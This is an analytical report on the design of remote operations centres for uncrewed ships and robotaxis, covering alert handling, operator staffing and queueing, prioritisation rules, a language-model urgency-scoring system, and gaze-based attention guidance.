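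IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2022), a guideline from the international body for electrical standards, explains how manufacturers should apply the scheme. It distinguishes older "symptomatic" alerts from "functional" ones and bases priority on the hazard to the ship's operation. A remote operator may not know what a symptomatic alert such as "receiver 2 input voltage low" means for the voyage, but a functional alert such as "no backup for satellite position" is clear.

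Alert priorities help only if operators notice them. Observers counted the bridge alerts on two ships. Both ships complied with the 2010 standard, yet Schliemann-Haug reports that no officer interviewed in the study distinguished between alarms and warnings. To them, anything that sounded and flashed was an alarm. The study suggests that ships may not systematically remove unnecessary alerts, and that the rules set no measurable limit on alert rates. A centre should therefore set its own limit and, before adding an alert, check that it would change what someone does.

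### The MASS Code's rules for operations centres

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code extends the 2010 standard to uncrewed ships and the centres that operate them. IMO recommends that, where practicable, each situation should trigger no more than one alert, and each alert should help the operator understand the consequences and choose an action. Only the station responsible for a task should be able to acknowledge or silence that task's alerts, although other stations may display them. The master should receive alerts at all times.

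A station that handles several ships should let its operator group alerts by ship and transfer any ship's alerts to another station. Grouping prevents the operator from mistaking an engine warning on one ship for a problem on another. Transfers let a colleague take over five quiet ships while the first operator deals with the sixth. The receiving operator should have to accept the transfer, because otherwise each operator may believe that the other is responsible.

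IMO also lists alerts that a conventional bridge would not need. These include alerts for a ship entering its fallback state, failing to reach it, or approaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for. Failures in the centre itself, such as a loss of power or a software fault, need alerts too.

An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, because the ships' problems may share a cause, such as GNSS interference or a bad software update. Applied literally, however, this rule could turn a minor condition, such as overdue chart updates on three ships, into an alarm that requires immediate action. Designers should define "abnormal" narrowly enough to exclude such minor conditions.

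The rule about several ships also has to work with the other two rules. If interference affects three ships, grouping by ship produces three alerts for one situation. A better display would show one shared alarm, "Satellite positions unreliable on ships 2, 4 and 5", and repeat it silently in each ship's list. The operator could then see both the common problem and how each ship was responding.

### One failure, eight alerts

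Suppose an uncrewed ship's GNSS receiver fails at 2.14 am. Within ten seconds, eight pieces of equipment raise alerts.

| Equipment | Alert | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Chart display | Position lost | Alarm |
| Autopilot | Cannot follow planned route; holding heading | Alarm |
| GNSS receiver | No output | Warning |
| AIS | Not sending position | Warning |
| Radar | Cannot align chart with radar picture | Warning |
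| Satellite link | Antenna using last known position | Warning |
| Ship's clock | Time source lost | Caution |
| Voyage recorder | Position data missing | Caution |

An operator who acknowledges these alerts one at a time might need a minute to realise that they have one cause. Software with a map of the ship's wiring can identify that cause immediately. It could sound a single alarm with the message "Satellite position lost. Autopilot holding heading 095. Radar working", and list the other alerts silently underneath. The operator would then know what has failed, what the ship is doing and which source is still available.

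IMO limits how far a designer can merge alerts. A combined alert may contain only alerts of the same priority, so this burst would produce at least three. The combined alert must sound again whenever a new alert joins it, and the crew normally cannot acknowledge the whole group at once. Alerts that the rules require individually must stay separate. The standard allows software to use additional knowledge to evaluate an alert before presenting it, which gives designers some freedom to treat consequences differently from causes.

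These restrictions cost time in a simple failure, but they protect the operator when a second fault occurs during the first.

### When suppression hides a second fault

At 2.15, the autopilot reports that the ship is 10 degrees off its heading. The steering gear has lost hydraulic pressure, and the ship is turning towards shallow water. The GNSS failure does not explain this alert, because the ship takes its heading from a gyrocompass, which does not need satellite signals. A designer who wanted to prevent bursts of alerts might have set the software to silence all autopilot alerts for two minutes after a loss of position, and the operator would then not hear this one.

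Suppressing every alert that follows another within a fixed time is risky even when the faults are unrelated. If alerts arrived at random at the average open-sea rate on the two passenger ships, another alert would arrive within any two-minute period about 27% of the time. At the rate in harbours and other confined waters, the figure would be about 60%. Most of these alerts would be unimportant, but a timer would suppress the important ones too.

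A safer rule is to silence an alert only if the wiring map shows that the first failure would cause it. The map does not show this for the off-heading alert, so that alert sounds as a new alarm. If the ship used a satellite compass instead, either the GNSS failure or a steering fault could explain the alert. The software should then still sound it, because a steering fault is dangerous, and suggest checking the rudder angle.

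The same problem can occur on roads. Suppose a mobile phone mast fails and 14 robotaxis lose contact within a minute. One alarm that reads "Network failure, 14 cars affected" is much more useful than 14 separate ones. But suppose one of them lost contact because a lorry hit it and damaged its antenna. To catch this, the software can check the last data from each car and separate from the group any car that braked hard or was outside the mast's coverage area. When the network returns, any car that does not reconnect within a few seconds should get its own alarm.

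At sea as well, the alerts caused by a GNSS failure should clear when the receiver starts working again. Any that remain probably have another cause, and the software should announce them again even if the operator has already acknowledged them.

A rule meant for crewed bridges could also hide faults from a remote operator. IMO says that when a central alert panel loses contact with a piece of equipment, it should show a warning and remove that equipment's alerts from its active list until contact returns. This is reasonable on a bridge, where an officer can still hear the equipment's own alarm. If a centre used the same rule for a whole ship, a broken satellite link would remove an active flooding alarm from the operator's screen. The centre should instead keep the ship's last known alerts on display, with the time of the last update and a clear sign that they may have changed.

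## Deciding which vehicle or vessel gets attention next

Even well-chosen alerts can arrive several at a time, and an operator can properly handle only one case at once. A centre therefore has to decide how many vehicles or ships each person should supervise, and which one waits when two need help at the same time.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can serve. The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from two durations. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to spend on the vehicle before leaving it alone again.

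fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a vehicle can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the operator can help ten others before returning to it, so the fan-out is 11.

Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising several drones, add the time a vehicle waits because the operator is busy or has not noticed that it needs help. If that averages 1.5 minutes per interaction, the fan-out falls to 5:

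10 ÷ (1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5

Halving the waiting time would raise the fan-out to 6.7, while halving the interaction time would raise it only to 6. A centre in this position would gain more from helping operators notice problems sooner than from helping them handle them faster.

Both formulas use averages, as though no two vehicles ever needed help at the same time. If 11 vehicles each needed a minute of help at random moments, then whenever one needed it, there would be about a 61% chance that another did too. With five vehicles, the chance would be about 32%. Fan-out is therefore better as an upper limit than as a staffing target.

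Neglect time also depends on the vehicle's fallback state. A lorry that has pulled off the motorway can wait much longer for an operator than a car stuck in a traffic lane, and Aurora (2026) says its lorries can pull off by themselves.

The frequency and duration of requests change as the software improves. Motional reported in a letter to Senator Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% at the time of the letter. If the easy cases disappear first, requests become rarer but take longer on average, so a centre has to keep measuring both.

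### Six ships per operator

The MUNIN project planned for each operator to monitor six uncrewed ships, which allows ten minutes per ship in each hour. If each ship needs ten minutes of attention after every 50 minutes alone, one operator can handle exactly six ships (a fan-out of six), with no time to spare. If switching to each ship took one extra minute, the operator would have 66 minutes of work an hour. If one ship needed 40 minutes, the other five would get four minutes each.

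Man and colleagues did not vary the number of ships, so their trial cannot show whether three would have been safer or ten would have been manageable. Each scenario also centred on one main problem, so the trial provides little evidence about two ships in serious trouble at once.

The collision scenario shows why interactions can take longer than planners expect. The operator delayed asking for help and later admitted, "I called the captain late". The operator had expected to solve the problem alone, and there was no rule for when to call. The captain then had to work out what was happening from shared screens and the operator's explanation. With a written rule, such as calling the captain whenever another ship will pass within half a mile in the next 15 minutes, a busy operator would not have to decide when to call.

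Besides the familiar worry about information overload, Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018) raise the concern in *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center* that an operator who moves between different kinds of ship may forget how each one behaves. This concern comes from earlier literature, not from a test of the six-ship plan.

Giving operators fewer ships is not always safer, because boredom can slow their responses. Ramos and colleagues cite a study in which 92% of uncrewed-aircraft operators reported moderate to total boredom. A single ratio of ships to operators also doesn't suit both the open sea and a harbour approach. A centre might start with six similar ships per operator in open water and far fewer near port, then test that arrangement in a simulator.

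### Requests as a queue

Staffing for robotaxis that ask for help resembles staffing for a telephone call centre. Waymo reported driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026. The number of requests per mile has to be assumed, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned withheld it. Suppose a car asks for help every 10 miles and each request takes 45 seconds.

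- Requests: 4,000,000 ÷ 10 = 400,000 a week, or about 40 a minute
- Work: 400,000 × 45 seconds = 5,000 hours a week
- Agents busy on average: 5,000 ÷ 168 hours = about 30

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty, so on average about 30 of them (43%) would be busy. At one request every five miles, about 60 would be busy, and at one every 50 miles, only six. The true number may be well below 30. Waymo told the senator in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. These requests take no staff time unless an agent has already begun to look at them.

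Thirty agents would not be enough for an average load of 30, because requests arrive irregularly and agents cannot use idle time to handle later requests. Erlang C, the standard formula for call centres, shows how much adding agents reduces waiting. It assumes that requests arrive independently at random and that their handling times vary widely around 45 seconds.

| Agents | Share of requests that wait | Average wait, all requests |
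|---|---|---|
| 31 | 80% | 36 s |
| 32 | 63% | 14 s |
| 35 | 28% | 2.6 s |
| 40 | 6% | 0.2 s |

Ten spare agents almost eliminate waiting, but only if any agent can take any request. Waymo matches each request with an agent certified for it. If the centre split its 40 agents into four specialist groups of ten with equal loads, 31% of requests would wait instead of 6%. Training agents across specialties for the most common requests keeps most of the benefit of one large group.

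Centres have to employ more people to cover breaks. According to May Mobility's letter, its assistants take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, as well as lunch, and spend about 84% of their time on site working. At that rate, keeping 35 seats occupied takes about 42 people.

### When requests arrive together

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says that the failure caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog, and that the slow answers added to congestion.

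Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with California's utilities regulator that its cars had met dark traffic signals since noon without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and at about 5.55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars were in the affected area at some point, and together they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people retrieved the remaining cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total does not measure the backlog alone.

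A centre with plenty of staff on average can still fall behind, as a hypothetical example shows. At 45 seconds per request, 70 agents can answer about 93 requests a minute, when 40 usually arrive. Suppose that 400 cars in one city each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for confirmation at half of them. That adds 100 requests a minute at first, for a total of 140. The backlog stops growing only because a waiting car cannot reach another signal, and by then about 185 of the 400 cars are standing still, each for about three and a half minutes. Cars in other cities wait just as long if the same agents serve all requests in order of arrival.

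At 100 extra requests a minute for an hour, the surge would have added 6,000 requests, or 1.5% of the assumed weekly total. A manager looking at weekly figures would hardly notice it.

The centre would need at least 105 agents to answer every request in this example. Making the cars ask less often would be more practical. If they asked at one dark signal in ten, the total would fall to 60 requests a minute, which would keep about 45 agents busy. Waymo has taken this approach and can now mark an area as having a power failure, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert.

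Fewer confirmations also give an operator fewer chances to catch a mistake. Before removing them, a centre should check how often operators' past answers differed from what the car would have done alone. It should also set a limit in advance, such as a two-minute wait, at which it stops sending cars into the affected area. Waymo did not suspend service until nearly an hour after the surge began, though it had already begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power.

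Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The backlog supports that view, but the software's frequent requests also contributed, because a cautious rule that works for one car can overwhelm a centre when hundreds of cars apply it at once.

Emergency services had to wait as well. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. A dispatcher's call should take priority over routine requests because it comes from someone who can see a problem that the car may not have recognised.

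Other shared causes can stop several cars at once. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, describes several cars causing traffic jams in November 2026 because they could not get through flooded streets. Campbell does not mention a shortage of operators. At sea, satellite interference could affect four of an operator's six ships within minutes. The operator would then do better to slow all four than to investigate the first thoroughly while the others continued at full speed.

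### Deciding who goes first

The simplest rule is first come, first served. It needs no estimate of danger, treats similar cases equally and prevents any request from waiting indefinitely. It works well while waits last only a few seconds. When waits are longer, a request about litter on a seat can delay help for a car that is blocking an ambulance.

Helping the most urgent case first avoids that problem, but can create another when urgent cases take a long time. In the example below, three robotaxis need the same operator. The harm column shows, in illustrative units, how much harm the operator would prevent by finishing each case one minute sooner.

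| Car | Situation | Harm per minute | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first to ask | Parked, with a possibly dirty cabin | 0.1 | 1 min |
| B, second to ask | Blocking an ambulance | 10 | 1 min |
| C, third to ask | In a collision, with a medical crew present | 12 | 6 min |

Working in order of arrival, the operator finishes A after one minute, B after two and C after eight. The total harm is 0.1 + 20 + 96, or about 116. Starting with C because it has the highest urgency raises the total to about 143, since the ambulance behind B waits seven minutes.

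The best order ranks the cars by harm per minute divided by the operator time each needs, highest first. B scores 10, C scores 2 and A scores 0.1, and serving them in that order reduces the total harm to about 95. This rule favours cases where a little operator time prevents a lot of harm. It gives the lowest total whenever harm grows steadily and the operator finishes each case before starting another.

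At sea, the harm from a delay often comes all at once, when a ship no longer has time to turn. The operator should normally take the case with the nearest deadline first, unless there is too little time to help. Suppose ship A must turn within three minutes and ship B within five, and each case would take the operator four minutes. Starting with A would make both ships miss their deadlines, whereas starting with B would let B turn in time and leave A to rely on its own collision-avoidance software.

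Priority should therefore depend on the expected benefit of the operator's help, which is the expected harm without help minus the expected harm with it. A ship in great danger can still come second because nobody ashore can act in time, or because its software is already making the right turn. A centre should let the software start such an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the operator.

Some requests also depend on one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis in the San Francisco power failure were blocking other robotaxis. If four are in a line, answering the third car's request achieves nothing until the first two have moved. Ranking software should raise the first car's priority for every vehicle it would release, and offer the whole line to one operator as a single case.

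### Scheduling a fleet that keeps changing

The three-car example includes only vehicles already known to need help. An operator who monitors ships continuously also has to decide when to check the ones that seem fine. Mathematicians call one version of this problem a restless bandit. "Bandit" is a nickname for a slot machine, and "restless" means that each machine changes even when nobody plays it. Similarly, the situation of a ship in fog can worsen while the operator watches another ship.

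One widely used solution, the Whittle index, works as follows:

1. Describe each ship's possible states, such as "recently checked" or "unchecked for an hour in fog".
2. Estimate how likely each state is to change into another, with and without the operator's attention.
3. Imagine that the centre receives a payment for leaving a ship alone. Calculate the payment at which leaving it and checking it would be equally good.
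4. Check the ship with the highest such payment, then update the states and repeat.

In a simplified example, a hidden problem has a 5% chance per hour of developing on a ship near port and a 1% chance per hour on a ship in open sea. The operator checked the ship near port five minutes ago and the ship in open sea an hour ago. The chance of a hidden problem is now about 0.4% on the ship near port and 1% on the ship in open sea, so the operator should check the ship in open sea next if a problem on either would be equally harmful.

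This method scores each ship separately, so the calculation stays manageable as the fleet grows. However, the probabilities in step two are hard to estimate for rare faults, and the usual version treats the vehicles as independent, so it would miss a line of robotaxis blocking one another. In 2022, Dahiya and colleagues applied restless bandits to assigning operators to robots, but a centre should still compare the method with a simple rotation on its own recorded cases.

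Software can also decide how carefully the operator should examine each case. Gupta and Srivastava (2023), in *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, tested this with 100 people recruited online, in five groups of 20. Each participant searched 48 short simulated underwater videos for mines while more videos joined the queue. They could watch at a slow speed or three times faster. They also pressed a key when a light turned red, and the researchers estimated workload from these reaction times.

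The researchers used the first group's results to train a model of how video speed affected workload and accuracy, then calculated the best speed for each combination of queue length and estimated workload. Their policy was to show slow videos when the queue was short and the participant was probably overloaded, and fast videos otherwise. Two other groups could also hand a video to software that found only 30% of mines.

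| Options | Participants chose | Policy chose | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or fast | 1,317 points | 1,666 points | 26.5% |
| Slow, fast or hand over | 911 points | 1,370 points | 50.3% |

Participants barely changed speed as the queue grew. They also tended to choose fast videos when their workload was high, which is when speed hurt their accuracy most. The 50.3% improvement is large partly because the participants who could hand over videos started from a much lower score. Even with the policy's help, their average score was lower than the average with only slow and fast videos. Giving operators an extra option can therefore make their scheduling worse.

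The comparison favours the policy somewhat, because the researchers designed it to maximise the same score they used to judge it. Participants also earned part of their bonus for reacting quickly to the light. The videos lasted 5 to 15 seconds, and no emergency interrupted them. The results support suggesting a quick or careful check depending on the queue, but they do not show that software can choose the right ship.

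### FleetAgent's urgency scores

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, uses a language model to rank automated cars. Each car sends a short message instead of video. The message contains nearby map lines, detected objects, their predicted movements and the car's planned path. The system selects the items most relevant to that path. The language model, which runs in a data centre, then describes the scene, evaluates the plan and assigns an urgency score from 0 to 10. The description is meant to help an operator understand the case quickly after switching from another car.

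The message is about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for a set of raw camera images. In tests on a public 5G network, it arrived in 80 to 200 milliseconds, while the images took 800 to 1,000. The model then took 4.4 seconds on average to respond. A car at 50 km/h travels about 61 metres in that time, so the score cannot replace emergency braking. A single processor handling one message at a time would need 3.7 hours to assess 3,000 cars once. The researchers also reduced the memory each message needs so that a processor can handle many at once.

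To train and test the system, the researchers used recorded human driving and created flawed plans by substituting a different kind of movement, such as accelerating where the driver had held a steady speed. Another AI model drafted the descriptions and scores, and people corrected them. A score of 0 meant safe and efficient, 5 meant safe but inefficient, and 10 meant an immediate danger. There were 12,754 training examples and 1,982 test examples.

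Peng and colleagues count a score as a failure if it is lower than the human-checked score or more than two points higher.

| System | Input | Urgency failures |
|---|---|---|
| FleetAgent | Compact message | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | The same information as text | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Overhead images of the scene | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same information as text | 15.1% |

The paper highlights a 19.9% reduction in failures, which compares FleetAgent with the last row. The absolute difference is three percentage points, and FleetAgent's advantage over GPT-4o is only 1.5 percentage points. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because they trained FleetAgent for this task and adapted the other models less.

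The 12.1% is hard to interpret because about 85% of the test plans came from human drivers, and most of these were presumably safe. If every human plan deserved a score of 0 and every flawed one a high score, a program that always answered 0 would fail only 14.6% of the time but miss every dangerous plan. Peng and colleagues do not report separately how many dangerous plans FleetAgent missed, which is the figure a centre would need most.

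The system was tested only on recorded data, and no operators used it. The savings in data are convincing, but it is not known whether the scores would direct operators to the right cars sooner.

### Problems that a ranking can hide

FleetAgent ranks a car using the objects that the car itself has detected. If the car's sensors miss a pedestrian, its message doesn't include the pedestrian, so a dangerous plan can look safe and the car can get a low score. The same can happen with a ship if a false satellite position shows it exactly on its planned route.

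Ranking vehicles and vessels for attention needs some evidence beyond the software's usual description of the scene. For a car, that evidence could include hard braking without a detected cause, a dirty camera or a call from the police. For a ship, it could be a radar picture that does not match the chart. Disagreement between sources should raise a vehicle or vessel's rank even when no source indicates danger, because the software's estimate of danger is then less reliable.

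Vehicles with low scores may also wait indefinitely while more urgent cases keep arriving. One solution is to raise a vehicle's score as it waits. Another is to set a maximum time between checks, such as 30 minutes for a ship in open water. Fixed limits suit a small group of ships but not 3,000 robotaxis, so a robotaxi centre could instead have operators inspect a random sample of cars that the software considers safe.

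Random checks also measure how often the ranking is wrong. If operators inspect 300 low-ranked cars and find no problems, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1%, or 30 cars in a fleet of 3,000. Without random checks, operators see only the vehicles the software shows them, so the ranking may look better than it is.

If two ships keep switching places in the ranking, an operator who always follows the higher-ranked one will keep losing track of both. The software should recommend a switch only when the benefit outweighs the disruption of leaving one case and returning to it later.

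Suppose an operator needs two more minutes to finish a case in which delay causes 2 units of harm a minute. A new case arrives that needs one minute of work and in which delay causes 3 units a minute. If the operator finishes the first case, the new one waits two minutes, which causes 6 units of harm. If the operator switches immediately and then needs 30 seconds to recall the first case, that case finishes a minute and a half later, which causes 3 units, so switching is better. If delay in the new case caused only 1 unit a minute, finishing the first case would be better because the wait would cause only 2 units.

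Designers can make it easier for an operator to return to a case by saving the camera views, the operator's notes and the unanswered question. They can also assign similar ships to the same operator, which reduces the risk that the operator will forget which ship turns slowly or has a faulty radar.

### Letting operators choose

Companies already use software to assign much of this work. Tesla told Senator Markey in a letter that its operators watch a queue of help requests but can connect to a car only when internal software assigns it. Waymo sends each request to a suitable agent, who then returns to a general pool. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a March 2026 hearing after the power failure that it was creating a triage system for operational problems. The company declined to say how many cars it had per remote operator or when it would have more capacity.

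Automatic assignment has advantages for short requests. Nobody spends time choosing, two people do not open the same case, and operators cannot leave difficult requests for their colleagues. The mine-search experiment also suggests that people judge a growing queue poorly. Restricting access also protects passengers' privacy.

An operator may have information that the ranking software lacks. For example, an operator who has just seen smoke through one car's camera may want to check on another car approaching the same street, even though that car has not sent a request for help. A system that lets operators connect only to the cars it assigns them would prevent this. The operator should at least be able to flag the area, which would raise the rank of every car heading towards it.

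Operators supervising ships have more room to choose which one to check next, because a case can last an hour and a captain may recognise a developing problem long before a threshold triggers an alert. The software could recommend the next ship, show the reason for the recommendation and display how long each of the others has gone unchecked. The operator could override the recommendation with one action, while the software would still enforce the maximum time between checks.

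No published trial has tested either arrangement in a working operations centre. A centre that lets operators override the ranking should record each override and what happened next. If operators who override the ranking often find problems that the software had ranked low, the ranking needs correcting. If overrides mostly delay more serious cases, operators need either better information about the queue or less freedom to rearrange it.

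## Guiding the operator's eyes, ears and hands at the workstation

Assigning an operator to the right ship may not help if the operator is looking at the wrong screen. Attention guidance is any method a system uses to direct an operator's attention towards one vehicle, display or cue ahead of others. Designers can build it into the workstation layout or add temporary cues, such as a flashing border.

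### What draws the eye

The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who also worked on the alert studies, explains where people look by four properties of each area of a display:

- Salience is how much the area stands out, for example because it flashes.
- Expectancy is how often the operator expects to find something new there.
- Value is how much that information matters to the task.
- Effort is how far the operator has to move their eyes or head to reach it.

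The first three attract the eye and effort discourages it, so the simplest version of the model is a sum:

attention to an area = salience + expectancy + value − effort

Researchers weight each of the four factors to suit the task. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) built the factors into MIDAS, a NASA program that simulates how people work with complex machines.

Suppose an operator is monitoring six uncrewed ships, with a map straight ahead, an alert list beside it and a video wall above. A small boat without AIS is drifting in front of ship 5. It gives no steady radar echo and appears only as a few grey pixels in that ship's camera feed, in the top corner of the wall. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 3.

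| Area | Salience | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Alert list | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Video from a ship entering port | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Video from ship 5 in open sea | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The model predicts that the operator will fail to notice the boat, although seeing it matters as much as seeing anything on the map. After weeks of empty water, the operator expects nothing new in that picture. Placing the picture beside the map would remove the effort of looking over to it and raise its total from 1 to 3. A flashing border would raise the total to 6, but software can add a border only if it has detected something. If the software misses the boat, the centre has to rely on the layout and on scheduled checks.

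The model has predicted pilots' attention well in aircraft cockpits. Wickens, Sebok and Bzost report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and where pilots looked in a realistic Boeing 747 cockpit. The correlations were above 0.95 in a simpler study of how well pilots noticed critical changes on their instruments. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) compared an extended version of the model with 25 studies of pilots who missed unexpected events, a situation closer to the case of the small boat.

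Pilots work with a familiar layout, and researchers can measure how often each instrument changes, but the designer of a new operations centre has to estimate these rates. The model is therefore more useful for comparing layouts than for predicting how many seconds an operator will spend on each screen. Steelman and McCarley (2017), in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*, recommend such models for narrowing down the possible layouts. *SEEV Modeler* describes a prototype tool for people without a mathematical background.

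### Where supervisors of ships and robots looked

In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) recorded the gaze of eight experienced navigators and vessel traffic operators as they supervised three uncrewed cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord in a 12-minute simulation. Two screens showed maps and a third showed video from the ships. In the six usable recordings, participants spent on average more than two-thirds of their viewing time on the maps, though one slightly preferred the video.

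About nine minutes in, one of the ships came onto a collision course with a leisure craft. The participants noticed within about 45 seconds and then looked mainly at the video, which they said they used to confirm what the map showed. But the craft was outside the camera's view, so it was visible only on the map.

Høstmark and colleagues suggest that this may have been attentional tunnelling, in which a person focuses on one thing and stops checking others. It may also have been sensible, since navigators learn to confirm a danger with a second source. In either case, a label such as "craft outside camera view" would have spared the participants the search. Less than a minute after the leisure craft turned away, a different ship hit a dock at 10 knots. The paper does not report how many participants anticipated this. The scenario was a recording, so nobody could intervene, and six people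 are too few to show how common tunnelling is.

People also look at whatever seems to be doing something interesting. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes a tool that records an operator's gaze, replays moments when it moved and asks the operator why. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views per robot. They tended to look across at the other robot when it was handling objects, and did so less than expected when it was driving or idle. One participant was bored while a robot was stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to find something new. This tendency would be a problem in a robotaxi centre, where the stationary car is often the one that needs help.

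A centre could use such a tool to adapt its displays to each operator. The evidence for doing so is weak, because every participant saw a different pair of videos and had to talk aloud while watching. Zhou and colleagues did not test any guidance. They also point out that eye tracking alone cannot show why someone looked away, and the operator's own explanation may not reveal the reason either. One participant could not tell whether the replay helped recall or "makes me fake remember".

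### A guidance loop

Gaze-based guidance uses an eye tracker, a camera that estimates where on the screens a person is looking. *Augmenting monitoring performance during multi UAV supervisory control with adaptive displays* describes the basic idea for drones. Software assesses the operator's monitoring in real time and changes the display to improve it. A complete loop has five steps.

1. Estimate what the operator has seen. The software records which panel the operator looked at and for how long. It also counts actions, such as opening a camera view, because eye trackers lose the eyes from time to time.
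2. Compare this with what matters now. The software keeps a list of important changes and removes those the operator has already dealt with. It can take the order from the method that ranks vehicles across the fleet.
3. Choose a cue. A coloured border may be enough if the operator is already looking at the right screen. An operator who has turned away needs a sound or a vibration.
4. Check that the cue worked. The operator's gaze should reach the right place, and for a serious hazard the operator should also do something about it. If neither happens, the software tries a stronger cue or alerts a colleague.
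5. Withdraw the cue as soon as it has worked or the condition has ended. Otherwise old cues accumulate and compete with new ones.

The eye trackers in the experiments described below had errors of between 0.3 and 1 degree. For someone sitting 1.25 metres from a screen, one degree is about two centimetres. That is accurate enough to tell which video picture the operator is viewing, but not which of two neighbouring ships on a map.

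The loop could also help an operator advising a single car. In the Austin school bus case, software could have checked whether the agent had looked at a camera view that showed the stop arm and, if not, highlighted that view before accepting the agent's wrong answer.

### Tests of gaze-based guidance

Few controlled experiments have tested gaze-based guidance for people supervising several vehicles. The main ones used simulated drones or robots.

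| Study | Participants and task | Guidance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EyeFrame* | 42 people, 4 to 10 robots | Frame round the panel unviewed for longest | Much higher scores with seven or more robots |
| Jei and colleagues | 25 military students, 3 drones | Messages and flashing if a change went unseen for 3 seconds | Higher scores overall; no faster decisions |
| Lim and colleagues | 30 volunteers, 6 drones | Colour changes and a suggested drone | 97.3% of tasks completed, against 95.4% |

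*EyeFrame*, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has the clearest design. Participants directed firefighting robots through a burning building, with each robot on its own panel. For one group, a red frame marked the panel they had gone longest without looking at, and a paler frame marked the one they had gone second longest without looking at. A frame disappeared once the participant had looked at the panel for a third of a second or clicked on it. A second group saw frames in random places, and a third saw no frames.

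The helpful frames also spread participants' attention more evenly. People in the other two groups spent too long on the panels in the middle of the screen. With seven or more robots, the helpful frames improved scores by about one standard deviation, a large effect.

This result depends partly on the game, in which a neglected panel was always more likely to need attention. In a real fleet, a ship near port needs checking more often than one in open sea. The researchers were working on a version that weights panels differently and another that uses the mouse instead of an eye tracker.

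*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) used a more realistic task. Each student commanded a simulated mission in which three drones searched for missiles ahead of a convoy. Four large displays showed the mission, and an eye tracker recorded the student's gaze on the main map. If the student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, a message or flashing box appeared. Each student did one mission with this guidance and one without.

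Scores were higher with guidance, but only among students who did the unaided mission first. This would be expected if the cues and practice helped about equally. Students who received guidance second would have benefited from both, while for those who received it first, the two effects would have cancelled out. The cues may therefore have worked, but Jei and colleagues recommend a new experiment with separate groups to rule out the effect of practice.

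It is also unclear how the cues helped, since 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. Some participants did describe using the messages, and one said they were a prompt to send another drone when one was lost.

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, found smaller gains. Each participant had 170 short tasks, and the share done correctly rose from 88.4% to 90.4%, so the improvement in the table is about three extra tasks per participant. The new display used gaze to suggest which drone to handle next, but it also changed colour as time ran out and showed the seconds remaining, so the experiment cannot show whether the gaze tracking added anything to these simpler changes.

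Fortmann and Mengeringhausen (2014) ran two earlier studies of visual cues for drone supervisors, reported in *Development and Evaluation of an Assistant System to Aid Monitoring Behavior*, and found benefits on many but not all measures. None of these experiments involved people supervising automated cars or ships. A transport centre that wants gaze-based guidance should therefore first try cheaper options, such as a better layout and a timer showing how long each ship has gone unchecked, and then test whether eye tracking improves on them.

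### Highlighting, dimming and moving windows

Highlighting works best when the software uses it sparingly. Jei and colleagues cite an experiment by Frame and others in which people interpreted military scenes. The participants identified the essential elements better when an aid marked only the most relevant ones than when it marked every person and vehicle. On a ship operator's map, a border round the one vessel failing to give way is more useful than borders round all 40 vessels in view.

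Dimming draws attention to an item by making everything else on the screen less prominent. It avoids adding another bright object to a crowded screen, but it can hide a hazard that the software has missed. Designers can safely dim decoration and routine labels, but they should leave camera pictures and radar echoes at full brightness, because an operator would find the missed hazard there.

Moving a window towards the centre of the operator's view makes it easier to look at. But if windows move often, operators can't rely on finding each ship's picture in the same place, and might give an instruction to the wrong ship. A safer design leaves the original window in place and opens a labelled copy beside the map. The gaze experiments did not test dimming or moving windows.

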